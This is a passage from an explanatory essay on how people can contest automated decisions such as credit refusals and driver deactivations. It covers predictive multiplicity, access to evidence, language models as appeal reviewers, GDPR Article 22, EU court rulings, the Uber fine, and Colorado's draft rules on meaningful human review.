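Freiesleben and colleagues propose that three kinds of evidence can justify reversing a decision. One is predictive multiplicity, the disagreement between equally good models. It arises because the people who train a model make many choices, some based on knowledge of lending and others arbitrary, such as the random seed that determines where training starts.

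Suppose the bank trains 100 equally good models, of which 35 approve our applicant and 65 refuse her. Her features justify one answer or the other. If they justify approval, 65 models are wrong about her, and if they justify refusal, 35 are. Either way, a model drawn at random is wrong about her with a probability of at least about 0.35. In general,

probability of an error ≥ the smaller of the share that approve and the share that refuse

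The figure is approximate because another 100 models might divide differently. The result also depends on her features being correct and on the bank having no good reason to prefer the model it used.

Nobody can tell from the bound which answer is wrong. The majority may be wrong, because 100 models trained on the same records can share a fault. The 35% figure applies to drawing a model before anyone knows what it will decide, so it isn't the chance that her refusal is wrong. If the bank had drawn one of the 35 models that approved her, the same figure would have applied to her approval.

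Multiplicity is therefore a good reason to look at her case again, but it can't justify a reversal by itself. It may also help only a few people, since Watson-Daniels and colleagues found few ambiguous results when they varied only the model. The bank also has to draw the models at random, without looking at her file, because otherwise it could choose 100 that agree.

### Wrong entries and missing facts

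A mistake in the file gives the applicant a more direct argument. If removing the third missed payment raises her score from 0.77 to 0.84, the bank's own model supports lending to her, and the bank can defend the refusal only by questioning that model. If the corrected score is 0.79, the file was wrong but the refusal stands. To find a mistake, she has to see her file, which may include public records about someone else with the same name. To learn whether correcting it would change the decision, she also needs what Freiesleben and colleagues call "what-if" access, which lets her run the model on a limited number of altered inputs.

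Her hospital stay is a different kind of evidence, because the file had no place to record it. Freiesleben and colleagues call facts outside the model's inputs overruling evidence if they would change the decision were the bank to consider them. Other examples are the drafts, handwritten notes and version history that a student uses to answer an accusation of cheating. The argument for considering such facts is the principle of total evidence, which holds that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence available.

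They also offer a proof that using more features never increases the expected number of normatively wrong decisions, provided that the predictions are as good as the features allow. The proof works for a threshold of 0.5, where both kinds of error count equally, but the result can fail at the bank's threshold of 0.8. Suppose 100 people have the same record and 81 of them would repay. The bank lends to all of them and makes 19 mistakes. It then learns a new fact that divides them into two groups of 50. In the first group, 45 would repay, so the bank still lends to them. In the second, only 36 would repay, which is 72%, so the bank refuses them. It now makes 41 mistakes, by lending to five people who default and refusing 36 who would have repaid. Its profit still rises, from $5,000 to $25,000, because a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns.

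Appeals avoid part of this problem, since applicants will mostly bring up facts that help them. But the bank then hears about one applicant's hospital stay and not about another's expensive holiday. It also has no model that includes the new fact, so the applicant has to persuade somebody how much it should count. Freiesleben and colleagues expect a negotiation, and think the bank has most reason to listen when its model predicts poorly or is uncertain about the applicant. Some wrong refusals are impossible to contest because no evidence of the mistake exists yet, as when an applicant will later win the lottery and would have repaid her loan.

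Supporting challenges costs the bank money, because it has to train extra models and answer letters, and it may also have to reveal commercial secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that a decision maker who can't support challenges should perhaps not automate the decision. Their argument is persuasive for a mortgage or a benefit, but less so for a small loan that the bank might stop offering if each refusal became expensive.

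### Enough to reopen a case

Huang and Grote are less dismissive of counterfactual explanations, mainly because they set a lower standard. They ask only for evidence strong enough to trigger a review, not to overturn the decision. By this standard, the person who could have borrowed 1,382 has a good case for a review, though the reviewer may still conclude that the refusal was right.

A counterfactual can be stronger evidence when it concerns discrimination. If an employer's model would have selected a man for an interview had he been white, with everything else the same, he may need no further evidence. Other cases require more. Employers turned down Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, for low-skilled service jobs after he took personality tests. Knowing that a better test score would have got him an interview would help him, but he would also have to show that his illness lowered the score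 and had little bearing on the job.

The employer usually chooses which counterfactual to give, and it can choose a harmless one. Huang and Grote point out that checking for discrimination can require many counterfactuals. For a woman who isn't white, changing only her race or only her gender might not have led to an interview, even though changing both would have. With three characteristics to vary, there are seven combinations to test, and with ten there are 1,023.

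Some errors are also hard to recognise. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan, Yaojun, whose hospital uses a model that predicts he is at high risk of chronic fatigue because of his diet. Vegan diets can lead to a shortage of iron, so the prediction is reasonable for most vegans. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to give patients too much iron. To use the explanation, he would have to know how diet, iron and his illness are connected. If the problem is a wrong number in a file, the bank could show people their records, which would be more reliable than hoping a counterfactual exposes it.

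Huang and Grote propose letting people run their own queries on the model, with help from caseworkers who know the law and the subject. This is close to the what-if access that Freiesleben and colleagues want, though it can be used for more than correcting a file. Both papers would limit the number of queries, because someone with unlimited queries might reconstruct the model or infer private information from its outputs.

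### Challenging the standard itself

Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out challenges to the decision maker's norms. They call a decision "normatively correct" if it fits the institution's aims, whether or not those aims are good. A loan applicant can therefore argue that she would repay, but not that the bank should accept more defaults. A student can argue that she didn't use AI in an exam, but not that the school should allow it. They exclude these challenges because most disputes never reach a court, and people have a better chance of winning if they appeal to principles the institution already accepts.

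This is a sensible way to negotiate, but it makes a person's case depend on how the institution describes its aims. A sick patient passed over by a hospital's model for predicting costs can contest the result if the hospital says it wants to find its sickest patients, but has no grounds to if it says it wants to find its most expensive ones.

Alfrink, Keller and colleagues take a broader view in *Contestable AI by Design* (2023). They describe contestability as protection against decision-making that is "fallible, unaccountable, illegitimate, and unjust", in a passage that Huang and Grote quote. A system can be illegitimate or unjust even when it follows its owner's norms perfectly.

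Many respondents to a 2019 Australian government consultation also wanted more than the correction of individual errors. The government had proposed an ethics framework for AI that included contestability as a principle. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed the 65 published submissions that discussed contestability or related ideas such as appeals and compensation. The government's draft would have let people challenge the use or output of an algorithm. Various respondents asked for the right to challenge its training data, features and decision rules, its effects on whole groups, and the part that people play in using it. One wanted the right to contest to extend to people whom an algorithm might affect in future. Most submissions came from academics and companies, so they are a poor guide to what the public wants.

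Relational equality supports the broader view. If a person can object only that the bank has misapplied its rules, nobody has to justify the rules to her. But Huang and Grote have good reason to separate the two kinds of challenge, because justifying a model for everyone takes different information from reviewing one decision. One applicant's appeal is also a poor place to change a threshold that affects every borrower. Class actions and challenges by public bodies or other groups, which some submissions suggested, are better suited to disputes about the design.

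### Explanations without evidence

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, lists five points at which a challenge can fail.

| Failure | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | An employer rejects someone and gives no reason | An explanation |
| Explanation without evidence | A lender cites a short credit history, but the applicant can't check its assessment | Access to evidence |
| Evidence without a forum | A platform removes a post and has no appeals process | A required appeals process |
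| Forum without standards | Reviewers can decide however they like | Published standards and precedents |
| Standards without remedies | A credit bureau admits an error but leaves it in the record | Required corrections |

Stewart argues that research and regulation have focused on opacity and neglected access to evidence. Stewart collected 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithms from 2012 to 2025, mostly American, and recorded whether challengers had obtained evidence about the system and whether they had won. Among the 120 cases that had ended, challengers won 101 of the 109 in which they had at least partial access (93%) and one of the 11 in which they had none (9%). Challengers with access did about equally well whether or not the organisation had explained its decision. Four challengers received a detailed explanation but no evidence, and all four lost.

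In one successful challenge, an American agency showed from the pattern of results that the tutoring company iTutorGroup had filtered out older job applicants, and the company settled for $365,000. In one that failed, Eric Loomis challenged a Wisconsin court's use of his COMPAS score but could not examine how the tool had weighed the facts about him. Even with full access to the evidence, six challengers to online platforms lost, which Stewart attributes to Section 230, an American law that shields platforms from many claims over what their users post.

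The gap between 93% and 9% is far too large to attribute to access. People with strong cases find it easier to get lawyers and evidence, and companies often settle when the evidence looks bad for them. Government agencies and large advocacy groups, which can choose their cases, had access in all of their cases that had ended. Stewart acknowledges these selection effects and makes no causal claim.

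The way Stewart classified the cases may also have widened the gap. In borderline cases, challengers who could make a specific, testable claim about the system counted as having partial access, while those with only a general complaint counted as having none. Challengers with weak cases were therefore more likely to be counted as having no access. Only one person classified the cases, and the paper reports ten losses without access in one place and twelve in another, but lists thirteen. The notes on three of the thirteen, all against Uber or Lyft, mention arbitration, so the main obstacle in those cases may have been the lack of a court rather than the lack of evidence.

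It is hard to see how anyone could show that a score is wrong without examining the score or the data behind it, so the case for access doesn't depend on these figures. Stewart proposes a right to test the system within 30 days of an adverse decision by running up to 50 altered inputs through the version that made the decision. In the paper's example, Maria, who is 58, scores 0.42 on a hiring test with a threshold of 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises her score to 0.71. The employer would then have to explain why the year matters.

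Freiesleben and colleagues consider this sort of counterfactual too weak to overturn a decision, and Stewart agrees that it only opens an appeal. It is useful because Maria chooses what to test. She could still misread the answer. For example, her score also rises to 0.69 when she replaces older programming tools on her CV with newer ones, which an employer might reasonably regard as different skills. Companies might also cheat by making the system behave better during tests, so Stewart recommends unannounced inspections.

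### How institutions push back

Contesting a decision can take years, even with a good case. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) used court documents, official statements and press coverage to trace 43 public disputes over time. They selected these from 87 candidates in news reports, earlier research and a database of AI incidents. The disputes range from benefit cuts to data centres and military contracts, so only some concern decisions about individuals.

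Institutions responded in six main ways. They denied responsibility, denied or played down the harm, tried to block the challenge, defended the algorithm, kept information secret, or made small concessions and delayed the rest. Air Canada, for example, argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own statements. Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, said the employers using it made the hiring decisions, but a court rejected that argument.

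Idaho cut disabled people's Medicaid support using a budget formula that it claimed was a trade secret. The claimants argued that the state had denied them a fair chance to challenge the cuts, an argument they could make without proving what was wrong with the formula. In 2017 they won a commitment to replace it. Pi and colleagues report that the state still hadn't fully done so in 2026, fourteen years after the dispute began. Stewart counts the same case as a success with full access to evidence, so the cases in that 93% may not all have brought the change that people won.

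Disputes ended faster when the harm was obvious, someone was clearly responsible and the institution had an easy alternative. In 2020 the British government dropped an algorithm for grading A-levels, the exams that decide university places, and used teachers' assessments instead. Pi and colleagues found that a strong campaign couldn't make up for the lack of a body able to enforce the result. Success for individuals and changes to the system didn't always come together. Arkansas repaid some people whose home care it had cut but resisted an audit of its algorithm. The chatbot company Character.AI restricted children's access before the families suing it had received anything.

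The study covers only disputes that attracted public attention, so it can't show how often institutions correct mistakes quietly or how many people give up after the first refusal.

### When even a lawyer can't see the evidence

Criminal defendants in the United States have a constitutional right to a lawyer, so they should be better placed than loan applicants to contest software's output about them. For *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, Jin and Salehi (2024) interviewed 13 public defenders, who represent people unable to pay for a lawyer, and four specialists who work with them. The interviews covered software that produces evidence, such as facial recognition, gunshot detectors and programs that interpret mixtures of DNA.

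The defenders sometimes didn't know that the police had used software. Several believed that officers hid their use of facial recognition, for instance by mentioning only an eyewitness. DNA reports could contain a software result without naming the program, and a lawyer who didn't know the terminology would miss it. Stewart's list begins with a person who doesn't know why an institution made a decision, but some defendants don't even know that a system was involved.

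When defenders did know, the records they needed often didn't exist. One specialist asked a company for its bug reports and learned it had none. A defender said police had to keep only a screenshot of the first eight of about 200 facial recognition matches. Laboratories often ran DNA software only on the prosecution's theory of who had contributed to a sample, and defenders couldn't rerun it themselves. Companies claimed trade secrets, and one asked experts to sign an agreement that, read strictly, would have barred them from telling the court about a fault without the company's permission.

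Defenders were also frustrated that when a judge allowed them to examine the software, prosecutors or companies sometimes withdrew the evidence. Prosecutors could instead offer a plea deal. The defendant might benefit, but no court would rule on whether the software was reliable, and the next defendant's lawyer would have to start again.

The interviews are evidence of obstacles but not of how common they are, and Jin and Salehi didn't interview police, prosecutors or developers. The obstacles still matter because these defendants had trained advocates, although those advocates had little time. According to a report that Jin and Salehi cite, some in New Orleans had until recently been able to give each client about seven minutes.

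### Language models as reviewers

Language models could read appeals much more cheaply than human reviewers. Lyons and colleagues found that only a couple of submissions considered using one AI system to review another, and that several insisted on a human reviewer. National Australia Bank pointed out that human reviewers can be biased and might not reach the same result twice.

How much a language model could help depends on what the appeal is about. If an applicant sends a bank statement showing that she made a payment on time, the model can compare it with her file, correct the entry and run the credit model again, and the new score settles the matter. If she sends a letter about a hospital stay, rerunning the credit model can't settle the appeal. The language model would have to decide whether the letter is genuine, whether the illness explains the missed payments and how far that should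 raise her estimated chance of repaying. If it learned from the bank's past decisions, it may just repeat them.

A high accuracy rate can also mislead. Suppose 1,000 people appeal and the original decision was wrong for 100 of them. A language model that judges 90% of each group correctly will reverse 90 of the 100 wrong decisions, but also 90 of the 900 right ones, so half its reversals will be mistakes. A trial with 30 appeals in the same proportions would contain only three wrong decisions, too few to show how often the model misses them. A trial should also include appeals that state the same facts in different ways, to check for the kind of bias that Kearney and colleagues found.

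As a safeguard, the agency could let the language model grant appeals but send every appeal it would reject to a person. In this example, people would still read 820 of the 1,000 appeals, so the agency would save less than a fifth of the work. The main gain would be faster decisions for people with simple, well-documented complaints.

### The persistent and the articulate

Appeals favour people who have time, confidence and a good command of the language. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 1,000 people, half of whom are well placed to appeal. If 40% of that half appeal, but only 10% of the others do, and every appeal succeeds, the bank corrects 200 mistakes in the first group and 50 in the second. The appeals process helps 250 people, but it also creates a gap, leaving 300 wrong refusals in the first group and 450 in the second.

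Abolishing appeals would close the gap by leaving all 1,000 people without loans, which would not help the 450. The objection is stronger when an agency has a fixed number of places, because the person who loses a place to someone else's successful appeal may need it more but be less likely to complain.

Huang and Grote suggest caseworkers to help people contest decisions, while Stewart proposes publicly funded testing services, reports in plain language and a standard set of tests that runs on request. All of these still require a person to come forward. Stewart estimates that the 200 million Americans who use credit dispute about 8 million credit-report items a year, and expects a right to test algorithms to attract similarly few requests. Few requests would keep costs down, but they wouldn't show that everyone else's records are correct.

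Institutions can also look for mistakes without waiting for complaints. The accounting firm KPMG wrote in a submission to the Australian government, "The onus of contest shouldn't rest solely with victims". A bank could send every refused applicant her file. It could calculate predictive multiplicity for all applicants and have someone review the cases on which its models disagree. When one appeal exposes a fault, the bank could search for the same fault in other files. The Australian department that ran Robodebt did not do this when it lost appeals.

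These checks would find the payment that belongs to somebody else, but not the stay in hospital. The bank can take the stay into account only if it asks about it and someone there has the authority to act on the answer.

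## Human review and the legal right to challenge a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has required many organisations to provide a person with that authority since the law took effect in 2018. Article 22 covers only some decisions, and it leaves organisations to work out most of what the review involves.

### Article 22 step by step

Suppose the bank that scored our applicant at 0.77 is in Germany. Article 22 gives her the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice treats this right as a ban on such decisions, so the bank's decision can be illegal even if she never complains.

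A loan refusal is solely automated if software compares the applicant's score with a cutoff of 0.8 and sends the refusal, but not if a loan officer considers the application and decides. Banks can't get around the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions by having someone click "confirm". According to guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The refusal also affects the applicant significantly enough for the rule to apply, since the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

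The ban has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A bank relying on either exception can therefore keep its automated refusals if it adds an appeal.

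The bank normally has a month to tell her what it has done about her request. But Article 22 doesn't specify what the reviewer must read, how long the reviewer must spend on the case, or whether the original decision is suspended in the meantime. She also gives her view after the software has decided, so it counts as voice only if the reviewer is willing to consider the case afresh.

Other articles of the GDPR let her see the data the bank holds about her and have mistakes corrected. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU law already gives people some rights to the evidence they need to contest a decision.

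The weak point of Article 22 is that it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If the bank gives an officer real authority to decide after seeing the score, a refused applicant loses all the protections of Article 22, even if the officer follows the score in nearly every case.

### Two rulings on credit scores

The Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, because the lender decided whether to lend.

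The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, people might not be able to get an explanation of their score, because the lender couldn't explain it and the agency wouldn't have to, since it hadn't made the decision. The Court did not say how strong the influence must be. The ruling also makes the agency responsible for providing a review, although it can't grant a loan even if it corrects the score.

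In February 2025 the Court ruled on what such companies must explain. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula or a description of every step would not meet this requirement. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

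This right is stronger than many companies had assumed, and because a company must explain what it actually did, it can't give a friendly but false explanation. But the Court added that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual explanation wouldn't show our applicant that one of her missed payments belonged to someone else. To find that out, she would also have to use her right to see her file.

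### Article 86 and the digital omnibus

Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. It applies even if the decision isn't solely automated, such as when a loan officer is involved. If the decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. However, Article 86 entitles her only to an explanation, so she needs another law to get the decision changed.

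The EU has postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems of this kind from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The delay is part of the digital omnibus on AI, one of two such sets of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify EU technology law. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter.

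Article 86 is in a later chapter, so its start date of August 2026 seems not to have moved. But the rule that defines which systems are high-risk is in the postponed part, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

In the other omnibus, the Commission proposes rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR so that a company could treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that Article 22 would then no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. By March 2026 a draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to have dropped the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in July that disagreement had delayed a vote planned for 29 June and that the proposal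 still had to go through the legislative process, so Article 22 was unchanged at that point.

### Uber's deactivated drivers

The largest fine under Article 22 so far concerns Uber drivers. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to the French data protection authority, CNIL, on behalf of the drivers, who numbered 171 according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Dutch authority took over the case because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam.

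The authority examined events between 2018 and 2022. It found that Uber's software temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers suspected of fraud and of drivers with low customer ratings. If a driver's ratings stayed low, the software could deactivate the account permanently. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), these counted as automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention". They were significant because a driver with a blocked account couldn't earn anything through Uber. The authority also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about these decisions.

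In *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling describes how the software flagged possible cheating. One sign was an unnecessary detour, which could raise the fare. Without data on road closures, the software would also have flagged a driver who took a longer route because a road was closed, and Uber blocked such accounts before anyone could ask the driver about the detour.

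The fine was €824,990,000, the second-largest under the GDPR. The decision is dated 17 August 2026 and became public four days later. The same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023, for failing to inform drivers, and €290 million in 2024, for transferring their data outside the EU.

Uber called the latest fine disproportionate. It says its policies include human review and a way for drivers to dispute suspensions, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it never automated permanent deactivations. It also says it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and leaves out suspected fraud, so it doesn't show how many drivers the software blocked in total. The European Data Protection Board reported in October that Uber had stopped the violations and appealed, with no final court ruling yet, so the dispute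 over permanent deactivations remains open.

The fine punishes a company for having no human involvement, so it gives little guidance on how much is enough. An Amsterdam appeal court had addressed that question in 2023, in a separate case brought by drivers Uber had removed for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their role in the decisions little more than symbolic, partly because Uber hadn't shown what qualifications and knowledge the staff had.

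Employers may face such questions next, since the European Data Protection Board has chosen recruitment as the subject of its coordinated enforcement action for 2027.

### When a human decision takes a case outside the law

Other legislators have drawn the line between human and automated decisions in different places. The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Law | Decisions covered | What the person can get |
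|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Human intervention, a chance to state her view and to contest, where an exception allows automation |
| UK, Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information and the same three safeguards |
| California, from 1 January 2027 | Significant decisions without human involvement | An opt-out or an appeal to a person, with exceptions |
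| Colorado, from 1 January 2027 | Consequential decisions that software materially influences | Correction of data, and human review where commercially reasonable |
| EU, Platform Work Directive | Decisions about platform workers that software makes or supports | An explanation and review; only a person may suspend or close an account |

The UK kept the safeguards but relaxed the ban. Since February 2026, British organisations have been able to automate most significant decisions without meeting one of the GDPR's three exceptions, provided they have another lawful basis for using the data. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Ministers can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement, without a new act of Parliament.

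California's rules define human review, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A business that meets this test falls outside the rules. The rules also don't require an opt-out or appeal for some hiring and admissions tools that assess only ability and don't discriminate unlawfully. A rejected job applicant may therefore have no right to a human appeal in the type of case that Narayanan finds demeaning.

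Laws that apply only when no human is involved in a decision give organisations a reason to add one. That may improve decisions, but the cheapest way to do it is to hire someone who quickly approves whatever the software recommends. Colorado's law avoids some of this problem because it covers software that helps a person decide. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) lists jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care and public benefits among the areas the law covers.

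The Platform Work Directive has the most specific rule. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must give the worker written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. The worker can request a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. Under these rules, a driver could explain the closed road to a named contact.

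### Colorado's attempt to define a real review

Colorado officials have tried to spell out what a reviewer must do. State law gives people a right to "meaningful human review", and the attorney general must adopt detailed rules before 1 January 2027. The Colorado Department of Law published the first draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), in August.

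That draft requires the reviewer, whenever feasible, to be someone who didn't make the original decision and doesn't work under the person who did. The reviewer must be trained and know the subject well enough for the stakes involved. Senior managers may not steer the result, and the company must protect the reviewer from retaliation. The company may not use automated decision systems to help with the review, which would apparently rule out using a language model to sift appeals. It has 45 days to finish the review and must give reasons specific to the person's evidence. It must also keep a record of who reviewed the case, when, and what evidence they had.

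The draft describes three cases. In the first, a landlord refuses to renew a tenant's lease because of rule violations, but the file doesn't show that investigators cleared her of some of them. The reviewer has to consider her evidence because the software never had it. In the second, a landlord refuses a tenant with a spotless record, so the reviewer has to find out whether the software is broken. In the third, a shop's software refuses a customer a credit card. The reviewer only has to check that the software worked properly and that her credit score was below the threshold.

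The outcome of our applicant's appeal may depend on what she writes. If she says only that she disagrees, the reviewer could treat her like the shop's customer and confirm the score without looking further. If she says that she missed the payments while she was in hospital, her case resembles the first tenant's, and the reviewer should read her evidence. To get that review, she would have to know which complaint to make. The draft requires the request form to let people explain themselves and add evidence, but a bank could do more by asking directly whether anything important is missing from the file.

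She would also need less proof that an entry is wrong than the people caught up in Robodebt did. If a company got the data from someone else and has no documents to support it, her statement that the data is wrong is enough under the draft. The company must then make the decision again with the corrected data and, where possible, suspend the original decision in the meantime.

The draft requires human review only where it is "commercially reasonable". The company has to prove that it isn't, based on factors such as the harm, the cost and the company's size. The draft presumes that review is reasonable when a decision severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic need, such as housing, but not when it denies someone a small loan.

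*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) sets out the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's view that a revised draft from October goes too far. The draft presumes that software influenced a decision if the decision maker saw an output about the person and reached a result consistent with it. Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful reviewer might have reached the same answer independently. His logic is right, but the company can rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review. Only the company could have such evidence, since the applicant has no way of knowing why an officer agreed with her score.

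The Chamber also wants companies to disclose only categories of data sources, such as "consumer reporting agencies", because it says naming every supplier may be impossible and could help fraudsters. Without the agency's name, the applicant with someone else's missed payment on her file might get the bank to correct its copy while the agency keeps sending the mistake to other lenders.

Others asked for more detail. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises a comment by Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who studies these rights. An applicant who learns only that an employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. If she learns that the employer recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, she can dispute the record, the requirement or the way the employer applied it.

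The law takes effect on 1 January, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it. People can't sue under the new law itself, so a person whose review was a sham depends on the attorney general choosing to enforce it. Until 2030, the attorney general must also give companies 60 days to fix a violation where a fix is possible.

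### How often reviewers disagree with the software

Officials who can overrule software often don't. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the result, but Jędrzej Niklas reported for the research group AlgorithmWatch in 2019 that they questioned fewer than one in 100. Explanations included lack of time, fear of their superiors and a belief that the computer was objective. In Spain, police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. A 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation found that officers kept the automatic score in 95% of cases.

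The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) argues that what matters is whether a reviewer has the practical ability and authority to override the software, not how often they do so. A low override rate may simply mean that the software is usually right. Suppose the software recommends 1,000 refusals, 100 of them wrongly, and three reviewers each handle the full set.

| Reviewer | Recommendations overturned | Wrong refusals corrected | Right refusals reversed |
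|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reads carefully | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Overturns 8% at random | 80 | 8 | 72 |

The careful reviewer agrees with the software 92% of the time, and someone who looked only at that figure might think she approves its decisions without checking them. The third reviewer agrees exactly as often but does more harm than good. An organisation could learn more by adding files with known errors to the reviewers' queue and counting how many errors they catch.

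*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares American bail judges' decisions to override a risk tool with what the tool would have achieved alone. About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better, and there were signs that they made more use of relevant information the tool lacked and were less likely to overreact to striking events.

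Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, also had information that the software lacked. A technical fault made the county's screening tool show some wrong risk scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They could compare the score with what the caller had told them and the family's records.

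These studies suggest that authority is necessary but does little good by itself. Polish staff rarely used theirs, and most of the bail judges used theirs badly. Reviewers also need facts that the model doesn't have, so it matters whether an appeal form accepts new evidence. They need enough time as well. An agency that gives a reviewer 90 cases in a seven-and-a-half-hour day allows five minutes for each, which is enough to confirm a score but not to check a letter from a hospital. Finally, reviewers need to be able to disagree safely, and both Colorado's draft and the Platform Work Directive protect them from punishment for overriding the software.

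### Reviewers who take the blame

The legal scholar Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require. The requirement then makes a faulty algorithm look safe enough to use. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency can blame the official who failed to catch the error, although the people who chose and built the system had much more control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had earlier called a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash.

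Green would require agencies, before they adopt an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to show evidence that their form of oversight works. Wang and colleagues want to put a similar burden of proof on developers. Green's proposal is a good answer to agencies that offer oversight as a reason to trust a bad tool, because an agency that couldn't show its reviewers catching errors would have to fix the review or give up the tool.

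His criticism applies less clearly to appeals. The Polish, Spanish and American studies all concern officials who see a recommendation while making the original decision, usually without hearing any objection to it. A reviewer who receives an appeal has a specific complaint and perhaps a document to check. That should make errors easier to find, though these studies didn't test whether it does. But appeals don't help people who never complain, so a right to appeal can't justify using a tool that makes many mistakes.

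### Laws that reach the design

A reviewer who hears our applicant's appeal will normally judge it by the bank's existing target and threshold. A few rules apply earlier, while an organisation can still change such choices. The GDPR requires an organisation to assess whether its use of personal data is necessary and proportionate before it starts any use that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. It must also seek the views of the people affected or their representatives "where appropriate", which gives it a lot of discretion. The organisation doesn't have to publish the assessment.

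The AI Act goes further into design by requiring developers of high-risk systems to document what a system is designed to optimise for and their main design choices and assumptions. They must also examine what their data are supposed to measure. The developer of a system like the hospital's would have to record that it used health costs to stand for medical need, which might prompt someone to question that choice. Regulators can demand these documents, but the Act gives patients and borrowers no general right to see them. Public bodies and lenders will also have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use certain high-risk systems. Because of the omnibus, these duties start in December 2027.

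Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required impact assessments, risk-management programmes and reasonable care to avoid discrimination. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the state's 2026 law leaves all of these out and concentrates on disclosure. The 2024 law never took effect, so nobody knows whether its assessments would have changed any designs. Under the 2026 law, developers must still tell the companies that use their software about its intended uses, training data and known limitations, but they don't have to consult the people it will be used to judge.

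The Platform Work Directive comes closest to giving affected people a say in the framing. Platforms must inform and consult workers' representatives, who can call on an expert, before they introduce an automated system or change it substantially. They must also evaluate the system's effects at least every two years, with the representatives involved. If a platform finds a high risk of discrimination at work or that decisions have infringed workers' rights, it must take steps that can include changing the system or stopping its use. The representatives can't veto a design, and Amsterdam's experience shows how easily an organisation can consult people and go ahead anyway. But drivers could at least argue about whether a detour should count as a sign of fraud before the software blocks anyone's account, while borrowers have no such representatives for a bank to consult.

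## What experiments show about how people judge automated procedures

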